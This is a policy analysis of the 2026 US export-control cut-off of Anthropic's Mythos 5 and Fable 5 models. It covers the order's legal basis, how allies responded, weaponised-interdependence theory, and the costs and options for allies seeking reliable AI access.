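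On June 26, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. All the organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, without saying what would justify doing so or promising any notice, hearing or appeal.

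### How an export rule reached allies and employees

American export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule exempts only citizens and permanent residents, so a British engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office was in the same position as a civil servant in London.

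The order took effect immediately because Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one this broadly.

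Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second power seems a strange basis for cutting off Canada, though a ban limited to China might have achieved little, because Chinese labs have used thousands of fake accounts to reach Claude and a spy agency could do the same. That helps explain why the order was worldwide, but not why Lutnick made no exception for well-known allied institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had just negotiated access to Mythos 5.

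It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau wider powers, had not become law.

The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a release of the technology because users might distill it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible case for controlling the weights, and perhaps answers that would help someone build a cyber weapon. Neither would obviously justify blocking every answer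 to every foreigner.

An American customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23. The order's legal weakness is little comfort to allies, though, because Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties and Anthropic obeyed the same evening. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and didn't have to.

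### What people said

Britain asked the White House for an exemption that weekend. An anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain didn't get an exemption.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the controls, and more than 100 eventually signed the request. They argued that other models, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi 2.7, already had similar abilities, so the controls hurt defenders without doing much to stop attackers (keepingpacenews, in *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*). Many had a professional interest in getting the models back, but they were also the people best able to judge how useful the models were.

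At their meeting in France from June 15 to 17, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). French President Emmanuel Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared they could lose it at any moment. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models.

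Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the risk of relying on a single AI provider to the 2008 financial crisis. "Nobody has done anything wrong", he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, but it would be a mistake to accept the situation and fail to diversify. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned of "digital colonization".

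Henna Virkkunen, the EU's senior official for technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). She already supported sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can keep using without another government's permission. Days earlier, she had presented an EU plan meant to ensure that nobody had a kill switch over Europe's critical systems.

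### What governments did

Several measures that commentators link to the cut-off were under way before it happened, and others brought allies closer to American suppliers.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Relation to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund | Before June 12 | Started earlier |
| EU proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act | June 3 | Started earlier |
| French domestic intelligence drops the American company Palantir for a French one | June | France cited the cut-off, but Palantir sells data analysis, not frontier models |
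| EU and several European governments join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative | Late June | Closer cooperation while the controls were still in force |
| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI | July | Seeks more reliable access to advanced models |
| French government and technology industry sign a digital and AI pact | September 10 | Aims at autonomy, but also reflects older EU goals |
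| ENISA begins testing Mythos 5 | September | Restores access that the EU had lost in June |

The sums are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. Britain's fund is about a thousandth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Kerry counts 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, an average of about three each, which suggests governments are spreading their money thinly. Few of these projects can be trying to match Anthropic.

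Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Moving some servers to Vienna would achieve little by itself, since an American company would still have to obey American orders. Europe would need its own copy of the model's weights and the legal right to keep running it.

By December, allies had most of their access back but no firm protection against losing it again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported in July that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access when it saw fit. The EU had to negotiate with Anthropic for months before ENISA could test Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get.

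Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release either, although comparable American organisations did, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist. Mythos 5.1 may have been an exception, because the institute reported in December that it had tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained its decision on 5.1. So an ally can lose early access through a company's choice as well as a government order.

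### The theory of weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. Their examples include the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

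A government can watch what passes through a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions capable of giving the orders. But using this power gives other countries a reason to bypass the hub, so a government that uses it often may eventually lose the power.

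Frontier AI fits the first half of the theory well. The strongest models come from three American companies, and Washington cut off access to two of those models in one evening. It could also use American AI companies to watch foreigners. The CLOUD Act, a US law, lets American authorities demand data that an American company holds abroad. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. The June order cut off access but did not involve collecting data.

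Washington didn't ask allies for anything in return, so the cut-off also wasn't coercion in the usual sense. The order couldn't separate allies from Americans. A clearer case of pressure came after the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email.

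CEPA says the cut-off showed that AI access is a "foreign policy lever". That description fits June 26 better than June 12, when it was premature because the order affected everyone at once. By June 26, Lutnick was approving organisations by name, and a government that can choose who gets a model can also ask for something in exchange.

The cut-off did less immediate damage than some reactions suggested. The Next Web reported that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been public for only three days. These users could go back to Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until June 9. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software lost more. For everyone else, the main harm was knowing that they could lose access again, perhaps to a model they had relied on for a year.

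The prediction that allies will leave has less support so far. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet. Kerry, who was then acting commerce secretary, says the distrust never fully went away. But three non-European companies still hold more than 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to European Commission figures cited in Alliancy's *Garder la main sur l'IA sans renoncer aux meilleurs modèles* (2026).

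Other cases suggest that customers do leave when they have an alternative. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, says that strict rules have encouraged foreign competitors before, in fields such as night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. AI users can already choose from several free Chinese models. A company can switch to one in days or months, while a country needs years to build its own satellite network.

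Some companies have started to protect themselves without dropping their current suppliers. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor said American companies were hurrying to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. In an interview five months after the cut-off, Francesca Zanolla of the World Economic Forum said the chief executives she works with want to be able to change suppliers without stopping work, and almost none want independence at every layer of the AI stack (Digitalic's *Sovranità dell'AI, il WEF*).

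### What each alternative would cost

An ally that wants to be less exposed has several choices, and it can combine them.

| Option | Cost | Ability given up | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models under agreed access rules | Normal fees, plus security commitments | None while access lasts | Washington could break the agreement, and American law still reaches the data |
| A national model | Very high, and it recurs with every new model | Probably a lot at first | American chips, and often American software |
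| A pooled project | High, but shared | Less than with a national model, if the partners cooperate well | American chips, and disputes among the partners |
| Chinese open weights on local computers | Mostly servers and engineers | Roughly four to eight months of progress | Hidden faults in the model, and Beijing could stop new releases |
| American models with a local open-weight backup | Fees, plus the cost of keeping the backup ready | Some, but only during a cut-off | American law still reaches data sent to the main model |

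Estimates of the cost of independence vary widely. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* (2026) contrasts the EU's upper estimate of €18 billion for sovereign AI with an estimate of €115 billion over ten years from research commissioned by CCIA Europe, which represents mostly American technology companies that would lose business if Europe bought from its own suppliers. Even the higher estimate, at €11.5 billion a year, is only around 2% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. That could pay for useful models and data centres, but it probably wouldn't keep Europe at the frontier.

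Arthur Mensch thinks the money would be worth spending, though Mistral, the French developer he co-founded, would obviously benefit from it. He warns that Europe will otherwise pay trillions of euros for second-rate export versions of American models. His warning has some basis, since ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after Mythos 5.1 was out, but most European customers can buy the same Fable models as Americans.

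The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require public bodies to choose suppliers using four levels of sovereignty. The lowest level requires data to stay in the EU, and the highest requires full control of the supply chain. Remote use of an AI model would count as a cloud service, but the law wouldn't cover the model itself. A European company could therefore meet some of the requirements and still depend on American chips or software that the US government can restrict.

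Pooling money would help smaller countries, and Macron has promoted a joint French and Indian AI effort. The main difficulty would be political, because the partners would have to agree on who owns the weights and who may use the model in a crisis. As with Belfield's proposed joint project, a country that held the only copy of the weights could lock the others out.

Chinese open-weight models give the best protection against an American cut-off for the least money, provided the ally already has the computers to run them. They also keep data away from American companies. But the ally would always be using a model some months behind the best, and it would have to guard against the censorship and insecure code that researchers have found in some Chinese models. It could avoid the Chinese supplier by choosing an American or European open-weight model, but that model would probably be even less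 capable.

For most ordinary uses, an American model with a local backup looks like the best value. Even if Washington repeated the June cut-off every year, a user with a backup would rely on the weaker model for only 18 days a year, or about 5% of the time, while a user who switched completely to open weights would rely on it all year. This reasoning doesn't apply to armed forces and emergency services, which might lose access during a crisis, when they need it most. They have a stronger case for paying to run everything important themselves.

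A backup model is useful only if it can take over when the main one is cut off. Hospital staff, for example, have to do more than download a model. They have to test it on real tasks, keep enough computing power available to run it, and make sure that the hospital's other software can switch to it.

### Whether Washington should keep the power

The United States has good reasons to want some power to cut off access. A developer can still withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. If officials honestly believe that foreign spies can use a model as a weapon, waiting weeks for a perfect investigation could be worse than an unnecessary suspension. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out this argument for suspending access before settling the technical dispute.

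Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to how officials did it, and wants Congress to create a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Some people suspect the administration singled the company out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, and Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. A clear process would make such motives harder to hide.

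The benefit of cutting off an American model also shrinks as others catch up. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking, came out only about two months after the June order. Withdrawing the best American model might still deny attackers the most advanced abilities for some months, but allied defenders would lose them for just as long.

Pablo Chavez proposes a compromise in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026). Washington would keep both its power to cut off access and its power to demand data, but would agree to limits when dealing with allies that meet its security conditions. The limits would cover only important systems, such as hospitals and critical infrastructure. On cut-offs, he suggests these rules:

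- The government could act only for specific reasons, such as sanctions evasion, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights.
- It would normally name the legal authority it was using, give notice and let the ally fix the problem first. A faster procedure would exist for real emergencies.
- It would try smaller steps before a full cut-off, and keep essential public services running even then.
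- If the worry was about a model rather than a particular user, it would have to justify the breadth of the restriction and choose the narrowest one that would work.

Chavez would apply similar restraint to data. In criminal cases, American authorities would normally ask a foreign government or hospital for its data directly, instead of going to its American cloud provider. He would test these promises, which allies don't have now, in deals under the American AI Exports Program and eventually have Congress turn them into law. His plan would also help American companies qualify for sensitive European contracts, and he used to hold policy jobs at Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn.

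The last of his rules on cut-offs would have mattered most in June. The Commerce Department could have tried to block unknown users while exempting ENISA, British government researchers and other established institutions from the start. A notice requirement alone might not have helped, because officials would probably have declared an emergency.

The US government has limited itself before. In 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, and in 2007 it promised to build new satellites without that ability. The example is encouraging but imperfect. The government removed the means of degrading the signal, whereas Chavez would leave it able to cut off AI. Europe was also already building its own satellite system, Galileo, and continued building it after the promise.

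A president could cancel promises made under the exports programme, and Congress could change a law, though not as quickly. Allies could give Washington a stronger reason to keep its promises by tying them to something it wants, such as allied cooperation on chip controls. That would be easier for the Netherlands or South Korea than for a country with no important place in the supply chain.

A narrower cut-off also requires Anthropic to know who its customers are. In June it cut off every customer because it couldn't tell them apart in 90 minutes. If allies register their hospitals and ministries in advance, the company could keep serving them during the next emergency. But the same list would let Washington cut off only one country's hospitals and ministries, so even an ally with good access rules would need a backup.
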